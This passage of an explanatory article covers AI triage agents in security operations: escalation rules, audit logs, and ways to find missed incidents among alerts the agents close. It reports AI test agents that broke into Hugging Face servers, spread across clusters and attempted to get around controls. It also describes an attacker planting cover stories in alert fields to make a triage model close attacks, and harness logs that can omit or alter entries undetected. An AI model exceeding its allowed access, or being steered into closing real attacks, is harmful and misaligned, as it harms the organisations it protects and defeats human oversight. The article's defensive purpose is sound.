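It is less clear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test. Their advice suggests that somebody could have stopped it. But OpenAI now plans to define which teams must respond to misbehaving agents, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so probably not everyone knew this at the time. The late-May observation fits the simpler pattern, in which a team learns something important but has no procedure for whom to inform.

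Under the alarm standards for process plants, engineers record how an operator should respond to each alarm, and how quickly, before they install it. Faculty members at the security advisory firm IANS similarly recommend, in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), that organisations using agents define thresholds for scanning, unauthorised access and attempts to get around controls, and attach a predefined action to each, such as isolating the agent.

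Authority alone is not enough either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, then withdrew it three days later. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their warning reached people who could have stopped the launch, but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried the update liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Although this was a product release and not a security incident, a rule that expert doubts block a release until someone has investigated them might have helped. The May observation at OpenAI had a different problem, because it first needed a route to the right people.

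### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since set a 30-minute deadline for its monitors to notify security and research staff after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to a page.

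Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless somebody can show that it is harmless. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Even if both deadlines run out in turn, the pause comes after about an hour. That would have been quick enough to matter at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of 13 hours to go from one compromised server to controlling several clusters. It would be slow against the typical criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's data, who reaches a second system in 29 minutes.

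The new rule's weak point is the term "false positive". Both the June alert and the responders' explanation of it were accurate. If staff may count "it's only the hacking test" as a false positive, the rule would have let the same test continue. OpenAI says it is developing severity levels that cover unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. Those levels would settle the June case, provided that the definitions make no exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Frequent needless pauses would also make tired responders more likely to declare alerts false, as alarm fatigue does elsewhere.

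OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of exactly this behaviour. A page would also have done no more than reach responders, as the alert did on 27 June.

### What OpenAI's account leaves out

OpenAI wrote the main account of its own failure. Its technical report describes the agents' actions almost hour by hour but gives much less detail about what people did. It does not identify the team that noticed the agents in May, whom that team told, or who approved the restart on 7 July, and it does not explain the on-call advice in June. OpenAI says a review of these processes is continuing. Its judgement of them also varies, since the technical report says early signals "could" have led to an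 earlier response and the summary says they "should" have.

Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records and published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period begins after the first three signals and ends before the last two, so their analysis covers none of the moments when people at OpenAI decided whether to act. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents.

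Jake Williams of IANS criticises the early July response. He argues that it was "nothing short of negligence" for the security team to know that agents were exploiting the software service and still not add monitoring that would have detected the next attempt.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reports that months before the intrusion, two employees emailed top executives that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep to the release schedule. The newspaper saw the messages. If the account is right, at least one warning reached people who could change the tests, and they prioritized the schedule. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously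 and has internal channels for them.

Fuller accounts may have to come from investigators. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's duty to report serious incidents with the most capable models applies only once a model is on the market, and the model behind most of the intrusion was never put on the market. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

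In early October, three former OpenAI safety employees said publicly that the company had dismissed them on a pretext. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues. If so, OpenAI could lose the kind of warning it had in May, when its staff noticed the agents a month before the monitoring tool did.

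## What must be recorded to check a threshold?

To check an escalation threshold, a reviewer needs a log of the system's actions and a record of which limit was in force and who chose it. Similarly, anyone reviewing OpenAI's July restart would need to know who approved it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our AI closes only low-risk alerts" specifies none of them. A checkable version would be that two named logs show that in September, under version 3 of the closing rule, the system closed an alert only if the model estimated the chance of a real incident at below 0.05%. One closed alert with an estimate of 0.2% would refute this claim.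 Confirming it requires an estimate for every closed alert, and if some are missing, the verdict under Zhao's scheme may have to be "undecidable".

### From questions to fields

| Question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| What did the system know? | The alert as the model received it, and every search with its exact terms, time and result |
| Which threshold applied? | The rule and its version, the cut-off, the model's score, and the versions of the model and prompt |
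| Who had set it? | The person who approved that version, with the date and the reason |
| What did the system decide? | The verdict, the rule that turned it into a closure or an escalation, and any human approval with its deadline |
| What followed? | The action that ran, its result, and anything people later learned about the alert |

A search can find records, find nothing, or fail. Tsegai and colleagues distinguished these results in their transcripts by saving the error message whenever the server rejected a query. The distinction matters because their agents treated empty searches as a sign of safety, and a failed search is even weaker evidence of safety than an empty one.

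*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the order of the steps also matters. An agent that disables an account and then looks up its owner takes the same two steps as a careful agent, but in the wrong order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also proposes recording the policy clause behind each decision, so that the policy's author can find the clause that caused a bad decision.

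### A record of one closed alert

This invented record concerns a night-time login that the system closed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | No. 48213, unfamiliar sign-in, 9 September 2026, 02:04 |
| Input | Stored copy of the alert: user, laptop identifier, network address, country |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version reported by the provider, temperature 0, prompt version 14 |
| Search 1 | User's logins in the past 7 days: 11 records |
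| Search 2 | Other alerts from this address in the past 3 days: none found |
| Search 3 | Laptop in the device inventory: failed, no answer after 30 seconds |
| Score | 0.03% chance of a real incident |
| Threshold in force | Close below 0.05% (closing rule, version 3, approved by the head of security on 1 September to match a $25 review and a $50,000 miss) |
| Verdict | False positive: "The employee is using a new laptop" |
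| Approver and deadline | None required |
| Action | Alert closed at 02:05 |
| Later outcome | 11 September: the employee reports a login she doesn't recognise, and an analyst reclassifies the alert as a real incident |

The system applied its threshold correctly, since 0.03% is below 0.05%. The weak point is that the model attributed the login to a new laptop even though the third search, the only one that could have confirmed this, had failed. If the log had contained only the score and the verdict, a checker might have blamed the threshold.

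### Elastic's approval record

At the action gate, the record also has to cover a person's approval. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* demonstrates this with a failing online checkout. An agent investigates and proposes to clear an outdated price cache on one server. The workflow then pauses and shows the reviewer the number of matching error messages, the target and the expected effect. The reviewer approves or declines, and can add notes. (The demonstration only simulates the repair.)

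Elastic says the record should link the evidence the reviewer saw, the exact action, the person who decided, the deadline, and what ran afterwards. The same evidence is kept for declined requests as for approved ones, so a checker can study refusals too. The whole workflow has a 30-minute limit, and Elastic warns customers never to treat silence as approval.

The sample code doesn't fully meet this standard. Elastic describes the case file as the lasting record, but the comment that the code adds to it contains the reviewer's notes and not the reviewer's name. A sample chat message also fills in "Approved by" with the reviewer's notes. The check after the repair runs immediately and counts error messages from the previous five minutes, so nearly all the messages it counts would predate the repair. A team that copies the code should fix both problems.

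Which system records the approval also matters. In an example Zhao invented, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to first grant permission that names the recipient and the file. The server's complete log contains no such permission, so the email broke the policy even though the agent had logged a confirmation.

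### Changing a threshold

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) treats prompts, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, so each change has an author and a date. It describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which model, prompt and settings were live at the time and who had approved them. In many organisations, that information is spread over several tools and email threads.

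For the closing rule in the example, a proposed version 4 might forbid the system to close an alert after a failed search. The change record would list alert 48213 as the reason and include a test on past alerts, a start date, a rollback plan, and the name of an approver other than the engineer who proposed the change. Version 4 would be easy to roll back because it only sends people more alerts. If a new version closes more alerts, restoring the old one doesn't reopen them, so the rollback plan should include a review of every alert that the old version would not have closed.

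The exact wording of prompts needs the same control. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured the consistency of a language model judge with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between two runs with an identical prompt was 0.90 to 0.95. Agreement between the original prompt and a reworded one with the same meaning was about 0.7, and replacing the label names with neutral codes lowered this to about 0.56. Renaming "false positive" to "benign" in a triage prompt could therefore move the threshold.

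### Replaying last month's alerts

If the log contains every score, a team can test a new cut-off without running the model again. Suppose the system received 30,000 alerts in September and sent 3,000 of them to people, and each review cost $25. The team applies three alternative rules to the stored records.

| Closing rule | Sent to people | Review cost | Known change in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
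| Below 0.05% (in force) | 3,000 | $75,000 | None |
| Below 0.1% | 2,400 | $60,000 | 1 more |
| Below 0.02% | 4,500 | $112,500 | At least 1 fewer |
| Below 0.05%, but never after a failed search | 3,120 | $78,000 | At least 1 fewer |

The 0.1% cut-off would have closed 600 alerts that analysts reviewed. The analysts found one real incident among them, so this cut-off would have saved $15,000 and cost $50,000. The 0.02% cut-off and the failed-search rule would both have caught alert 48213, but the failed-search rule needs 120 extra reviews instead of 1,500.

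Replaying logged alerts under a different rule is more informative about looser rules than about stricter ones. People have already judged the alerts that a looser rule would newly close. Nobody has read most of the alerts that a stricter rule would newly escalate, so the log shows how many more alerts people would have to review, but only some of the incidents they would catch, namely those that were discovered later. Someone has to review a sample of the closed alerts to estimate the rest.

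The 600 alerts are too few to check even the looser rule. If analysts had found no incidents among them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, ten times the limit. A rule can also fit one month's data too closely. Canale set his cut-offs using three simulated periods and tested them on seven others, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. His best pipelines averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false alarms a day, but each exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven periods. The failed-search rule needs a similar test because the team designed it around a known incident.

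A replay also assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. Analysts with 4,500 cases may read each one less carefully than analysts with 3,000, and attackers may adapt to the new limit. Past decisions can also affect later ones. Elastic's triage agents read analysts' recent reasons for closing similar cases, so a different cut-off would have changed what the agents read. At the action gate, a replay can show that a lower limit would have let an agent restart a server, but not whether the restart would have worked.

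### Running the model again

Stored scores can't be used to test a new model or prompt, so the team has to run the new version on the old inputs. If the new version is an agent, it may make a search that its predecessor never made, in logs that have since expired. The old model may also become unavailable. Jajodia and colleagues could not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on newly added tasks because its developer had retired it.

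The same model can also give different verdicts on the same input. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word, reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models used as judges still had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% between repeated runs. One cause is that providers process requests in batches and on different machines (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Canale got identical verdicts on all 169 alerts in one repeated run, but Gemini 4 was inconsistent in his tests.

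A model can repeat its verdict but give a different probability. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test that asked five commercial decision models the same questions twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. One model's probabilities were also identical, but the others' moved by an average of 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The shifts may be smaller for probabilities near zero, but even a tiny shift could move a score across a cut-off of 0.05%. A later run therefore can't establish the original score, so the system must save it when the model produces it.

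Before a team attributes changed verdicts to a new model, it should measure how much the old model's verdicts vary between runs. If the new model changes 35 of 1,000 verdicts and a second run of the old model changes 30, there is little evidence that the update had an effect. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends at least five runs per item, and warns that even after five identical verdicts, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as about 45%.

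The record also needs the exact model version, because a vendor's update can change the model's behaviour even if the settings stay the same. If the vendor doesn't disclose the version, the customer can only log the date and watch for sudden shifts in the scores.

### Explanations as evidence

A model's written explanation is useful as a list of claims to check, but it is poor evidence of what caused the verdict. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The models often invented a derivation of that answer without mentioning the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that such reasoning can be persuasive enough to create misplaced trust.

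Some of the evidence is more favorable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. A simple alert may not require much reasoning, though, so this finding might not apply to many closures.

An attacker can also supply the explanation a model gives for its verdict. In Canale's simulation, an automated attacker wrote text into fields it controlled, saw the model's verdict and tried again. Flash-lite had kept 27 of 46 attacks open without this text, and within eight attempts the attacker got it to close 56% of those 27. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that a debugger was "authorized by the SRE [site reliability engineering] team for a production hotfix". A model that repeats such a story in its explanation may be describing its reasoning accurately and still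 be wrong. A checker should look for a search that confirmed the authorisation.

Another check is to remove the evidence the explanation relies on and run the model several more times. If the verdict stays the same, either that evidence didn't decide it or the remaining evidence was enough. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies a similar test to the reasoning, altering it to see whether the answer changes.

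### Who should write the log

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Many such logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents, notes that a hash chain reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it.

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written, or that it was never written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model and writes the log. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28. In each of the 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness writes the record. An append-only ledger such as AIDA's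 also can't reveal what the program that writes it left out.

Omissions also happen by accident. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one experiment. Careful reading doesn't solve the problem, because panels of three people noticed the changes in only 37% of the records the researchers had altered.

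A second log that the harness can't write to works much better. Dai and colleagues used one to record all traffic between the harness and the model, along with every process the harness started. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Whoever runs the second log could still rewrite it, so the researchers also obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched.

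The closing gate allows a simpler comparison because the detection software keeps its own list of alerts. If it raised 30,000 alerts in September and the triage log contains 29,996 decisions, four decisions are missing. The people who run the triage agent should not be able to edit the list of alerts.

### Sensitive data in the log

A full record may contain employees' locations, private emails and passwords that someone typed into the wrong field. An intruder who read it would also learn which alerts the system tends to close. Zhao recommends that the second log keep only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and storage time.

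This conflicts with replay, which needs the full input to test a new model. One compromise is to keep scores, rule versions and outcomes for years but delete emails and search results after a few months, unless the law requires logs to be kept longer. The team can then still test a new cut-off on the old scores, but it can no longer run a new model on those alerts or find out what the old model missed.

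## How can misses be found among closed alerts?

A complete log shows why the system closed an alert, but not whether closing it was right. Analysts judge the alerts that the system escalates, but most closed alerts have been judged only by the system, so a team needs other evidence to find its miss rate.

### Verdicts only on escalated alerts

Researchers call this the problem of **selective labels**. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as past decisions hiding the true outcome of some cases, and argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often can't fix it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing the problem when he advised a company that made small loans. He could check an AI system's decision to refuse a loan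 that an officer had approved, because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid it, but he couldn't check the system's decision to accept someone an officer had refused, because that person had no loan to repay. Closed alerts are like the applicants whom the officers refused.

The same problem in medicine is called **verification bias**. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after a suspicious test result, so they rarely learn about the cancers the test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan flags 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 also have a biopsy, which finds disease in five.

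Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan missed five of 55 cases, or 9%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had biopsies. Five of those 40 were ill, so about 50 of the 400 probably were. Scaling up the abnormal scans in the same way gives 67 detected cases to set against the 50 missed ones, a miss rate of 43%. A security team that divides its known misses by its known incidents makes the same mistake as someone who reports the 9%.

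The corrected miss rate depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two ill patients instead of five, it would be 23%. With one it would be 13%, and with none, zero. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity (no missed cases) after correction. A single missed case in the data would have lowered that to 70%.

If nothing bad happens after an alert is closed, that doesn't prove that closing it was correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers accepted the absence of a later embolism as confirmation. According to the article, a test looks more accurate than it is when its positive results are checked better than its negative ones. The absence of later trouble is even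 weaker evidence in a SOC, because intruders try not to be noticed.

### How retraining can entrench a miss

Missing verdicts do more damage when a model learns from the remaining ones. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a model retrained only on cases above a threshold can end up as different as its settings allow from a model trained with every label.

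The proof uses an example that translates easily to alerts. Suppose 90% of alerts are type A, 10% are type B, and all the alerts are real incidents. The model has one adjustable number. Raising it increases the model's confidence that type B alerts are real and, equally, its confidence that type A alerts are harmless. At first, the model escalates only type B. Analysts confirm all of these alerts, so retraining raises the number to its maximum. The model then has the highest possible confidence that type A alerts, which are 90% of the incidents, are harmless. If analysts had judged both types, the same training would have set the number to zero, and the model would have escalated everything.

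Real models are more flexible, so they would probably learn nothing about type A rather than the opposite of the truth. But the error becomes entrenched in any model if the team labels the alerts the system closed as harmless and trains on them. Each miss then trains the next version to close similar alerts.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to train a model. For each case without a label, the training assumes roughly the worst outcome that a known range of probabilities allows. In a simulated lending market, this came close to training with all the labels. A narrower range gives a tighter guarantee on how far the model can be from the right one. A security team can narrow the range only by having people judge some of the alerts that the system would close.

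### Sampling at random

An audit sample is a set of closed alerts that people review to estimate how many real incidents the system missed. Suppose a system closes 9,000 alerts in a month, four of them real incidents, and reviewers read a random 300. Each miss has a 1 in 30 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes none of the four is about (29/30)⁴, or 87%, so the audit has about a 13% chance of finding at least one.

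The most likely result is therefore a clean sample, which is easy to over-interpret. If 1% of closures were misses, a sample of 300 would still be clean about 5% of the time, so a clean sample rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. (In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size.) But 1% of 9,000 closures is 90 missed incidents. Suppose analysts confirmed 36 real incidents among the month's escalated alerts and 4 more were wrongly closed. The true share of incidents missed is then 4 out of 40, or 10%, yet the clean sample is compatible with a share as high as 90 out of 126, or 71%.

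With a review costing $25 and a miss costing $50,000, an alert could be closed only if the chance of a miss was below 0.05%. To show that the overall share of misses among closed alerts is below that limit, the team would need to review a sample of about 6,000 and find no misses. At 300 alerts a month, this would take 20 months, and the model could not change during that time.

Random sampling is also an expensive way to catch intruders. The team spends $7,500 a month and finds a miss every seven or eight months, so each one costs about $56,000 to find, slightly more than the damage from a miss. Sampling mainly protects against a large failure. If a model update raised the number of misses from four to 200, a random sample of 300 would almost certainly contain at least one of them.

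These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every incident. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict caught only 54% of the phishing emails, compared with 83% for analysts who worked unaided. If reviewers recognise only 54% of incidents, the audit's chance of finding a miss falls from 13% to 7%. Reviewers should therefore not see the system's verdict, and ideally shouldn't know that the system closed the alert.

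### Sampling near the threshold

Reviewers have better odds if they look where the model was least sure. Suppose three of the four misses are among the 900 closed alerts with scores nearest the threshold. A sample of 300 from this group has about a 70% chance of containing at least one of them:

1 − (600/900 × 599/899 × 598/898) ≈ 0.70

On average, this audit finds one miss for $7,500. It can also show that the threshold is in the wrong place. Three misses in 900 closures is a miss rate of 0.33%, nearly seven times the 0.05% limit. Escalating all 900 would cost $22,500 and prevent $150,000 of damage.

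An audit of only these alerts cannot find the fourth miss, which is among the other 8,100. The model was more confident about that one, and such misses may be the most important to find. The ModernBERT detector that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested gave many attacks of an unfamiliar kind less than a 5% probability of being attacks. Audits therefore still need some random sampling, even though most of the samples will be clean.

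There is also a statistical reason to sample closed alerts at random. When only some cases have labels, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a definite estimate of performance only under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded data, whether a case is labeled must not depend on its true outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. Random sampling satisfies both by design, but a fixed threshold violates the second because alerts below it never get a human verdict.

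A team could split its 300 reviews, with 200 for the 900 alerts near the threshold and 100 for the other 8,100. It would then have to weight the results, counting each miss found near the threshold as 4.5 misses (900/200) and each miss found elsewhere as 81 (8,100/100). Whether the sample happens to include one miss from the larger group can therefore change the monthly estimate by 81, for the same reason that one patient changed the corrected figures in medicine. Pooling several months of reviews reduces this effect.

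A system can escalate a small random share of the alerts it would otherwise close, so that analysts review them before closure rather than after. Escalating 1% means 90 alerts a month, at a cost of $2,250. Analysts receive these alerts in the normal queue without the system's verdict, while the logs are still available and there may still be time to stop an attack. A separate program should make the random choice so that neither the model nor an attacker can predict it.

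### The elusion test

Lawyers in the United States have an established version of this audit. In a lawsuit, a company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Search terms or software set most of these documents aside unread. In the **elusion test**, people review a random sample of the discarded documents, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reports that the test is joining or even displacing the industry's older validation method.

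A low elusion rate can mislead, as Favro shows in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a July 2023 court order. Favro was the special master, an expert whom the court appointed to settle disputes over evidence in a patent case. Deal Genius had reviewed 2,397 of the 662,502 documents that the searches had set aside and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro calculated that about 530 relevant documents remained in the full set. Because the review found only two, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

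O2COOL then proposed a more specific search, which included the names of two people. It returned 28 documents, all relevant and none of them in the random sample. A random sample of that size had only about a 10% chance of including any of the 28, so their absence was unsurprising, but Favro took it as a reason to doubt the elusion test. The random sample estimated how many relevant documents remained, and the targeted search found some of them. Favro also ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

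The elusion rate is the share of closures that are wrong, so it can be tiny even when the miss rate is high. Favro mentions 2% as a benchmark that parties might agree on, which would allow 180 misses among 9,000 closed alerts. ACEDS also warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate how much a review found, and recommends sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. In a SOC, that means having a second analyst recheck some escalated alerts that the first one marked harmless. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may identify a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

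The court required Deal Genius to disclose how many documents it had discarded, how many of those it had sampled and how many of the sampled documents it then produced as relevant. A security vendor could publish the corresponding three numbers for closed alerts. The performance pages for Microsoft's and Google's triage agents don't include them.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the team puts a harmless imitation of an incident into the stream of alerts and checks whether the system escalates it. For example, a tester could sign in to a dummy employee account at two in the morning through an anonymising service. Because the team knows which alert should be escalated, it doesn't have to search thousands of closed alerts for a miss.

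Airports have long used this method. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals the test. The tests measure screeners' performance and give them practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see.

Suppose a system closes five of 50 seeded incidents. The estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. If analysts confirmed 36 real incidents in the same month, this range implies about two to ten misses. The random sample of 300, in which reviewers found no misses, could only rule out more than 90 misses. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the team would need about 60 seeded incidents without a miss.

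That precision holds only for incidents like the seeded ones. Test writers usually imitate attacks they know, and they may have tuned the rules against those same attacks. Canale's pipeline found 88% of familiar attacks but only 17% of new types, so fifty seeds of familiar types would have made it look far better than it was. Someone outside the tuning team should therefore choose the seeds, and at least some should imitate techniques that nobody has written a rule for.

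The system may learn to recognise dummy accounts if their names follow a pattern. Neither the agent nor the analysts should be able to read the list of seeds, but the person who would lock accounts or call the police needs to be able to confirm immediately that an incident is a test. After the test, the team should remove the seeds from training data and from the case history that agents consult.

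### Running two versions side by side

Before a team adopts a new model or threshold, it can run the new version alongside the old one on every alert, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. Unlike a replay of old alerts, this lets a new agent search live logs.

Suppose the two versions agree on 9,700 of 10,000 alerts. The old version alone escalates 180, which analysts have already judged. The new version alone escalates 120, which nobody has read. D'Amour calls such cases an "ambiguous set", because without outcomes anything from none to all of them could be real incidents. Reading the 120 costs $3,000 and removes the ambiguity. If they contain three real incidents and the 180 contain one, the new version would have had two fewer misses. The team can choose between the versions without knowing how many incidents both closed.

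Legal reviewers use a similar check when search terms change. EDRM's *Validation of Results*, a guide for e-discovery teams, describes "dropped item validation", in which reviewers sample the documents that the old search returned and the new one does not. When a team loosens a closing rule, the dropped items are the alerts that used to reach an analyst but no longer do.

Similarly, a team can permanently run a second model on closed alerts and have people review those on which the two models disagree. The results of Tsegai and colleagues suggest how much this could help. Of the 1,112 alerts that Direct-Prompt closed, at least one of the other four approaches would have escalated 207, including 65 of its 91 misses. Reviewing only those 207 alerts would have found 71% of the misses by checking 19% of the closures.

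All five approaches closed the remaining 26 attack alerts. They all ran on the same model, so a different model might have caught some of these. But models from different companies can also miss the same kinds of attack, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a closure was right and can't replace the random sample.

### Tracing an incident back

After each confirmed incident, responders can look for earlier misses by searching closed alerts from, say, the previous three months for the same user, machine or network address. In the invented record of alert 48213, an employee reported a login two days after the system had closed the alert about it. The responders would count that closure as a miss, then check whether the system had closed other alerts from the same intrusion.

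They should also search for other closures with the same fault. For example, a query for closed alerts that the system attributed to a new laptop after an inventory search failed might return 40 results. Reading those would cost $1,000 and would be far more likely to uncover a miss than reading 40 random alerts. O2COOL's search for two names was the same kind of check.

Tracing finds only misses connected to incidents somebody eventually noticed, so it gives a minimum count. That count also rises over time, because some intrusions are discovered months later. A team that counted January's misses in February should count them again in the summer before comparing January with later months.

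### Watching for drift

A threshold that worked at launch can fail later even if nobody changes it. The false alarm rate of Canale's malware classifier rose from the intended 0.1% to 0.35% and 0.62% in two later months. Canale advises monitoring how often the threshold raises an alert instead of the quality of the ranking.

A team can check the share of alerts a system closes every day, because it doesn't need to know which alerts are real. If a system normally closes 900 of 1,000 alerts a day and the alerts are independent, chance alone moves that number by nine or ten on a typical day. A rise to 930 would then be worth investigating. In practice, alerts often arrive in bursts, so the team should take the normal range from its own history. It should do this separately for each type of alert, because a fall in closed phishing alerts could otherwise offset a rise in closed login alerts.

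A change in the rate doesn't show whether the system or the world changed. Over the eleven months of Canale's test, families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The classifier detected between 70% and 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. Retraining every month kept overall detection between 96% and 99.5%. But the dataset had a correct label for every file, including those the classifier had passed as harmless. A SOC that retrained monthly on its escalated alerts would lack labels for new attacks the system closed, so it needs the audit samples before it can expect the same benefit.

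### A review schedule

The schedule below is for the hypothetical system that closes 9,000 alerts a month. The schedule's limits follow from a cost of $25 per review, a cost of $50,000 per miss and a tolerated miss rate of 5%.

| Who | What they check | How often | Result that forces a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift lead | Share of alerts closed, by type and model version | Daily | Outside the normal range: review a sample of the extra closures, and restore the old version if any is a real incident |
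| Analysts in the normal queue | A random 1% of would-be closures (90 alerts) | Continuously | Any real incident: search for similar closures and revise the rule that allowed it |
| Senior analyst outside the tuning team | 300 of the 900 closures nearest the threshold | Monthly | Any real incident: escalate all alerts in this range until the threshold's owner has reset it |
| Testers outside the tuning team | 50 seeded incidents | Quarterly, and before a new model takes over | Six or more misses: stop automatic closure for the types that failed |
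| Incident lead | Earlier closures linked to a confirmed incident | After every incident | Any linked closure: count it as a miss and add its pattern to the next seeded test |
| Owner of the closing rule | Disagreements between the old and new versions | Before every change | More misses with the new version: keep the old one |
| Manager who accepted the cost figures | All of these results, plus review costs and losses | Twice a year | Costs or miss rates outside the accepted range: set a new threshold |

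The limit of six seeded misses allows for chance, since a system with a true miss rate of 5% would miss six or more of 50 only about 4% of the time. Five misses would not trigger the rule but would be a good reason to run another 50 tests. The random 1% adds up to 1,080 alerts a year, and a year without a miss among them would put the share of wrong closures below about 0.3%. That bound is still six times the 0.05% limit, so the team can't rely on this check alone.

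The two monthly samples total 390 reviews and cost $9,750, compared with $225,000 for reading every closed alert. A team that can't afford $9,750 could halve the sample near the threshold, but it should keep the random sample, because that is the only check in the table that can find a kind of miss nobody has thought of.

Busy teams tend to postpone audits, so the schedule also needs a default action for missed ones. For example, if nobody has completed the monthly audit within two weeks of its due date, the system could start escalating the 900 alerts nearest the threshold. The team that skipped the audit would have to handle the extra work, and its manager would soon hear about it.
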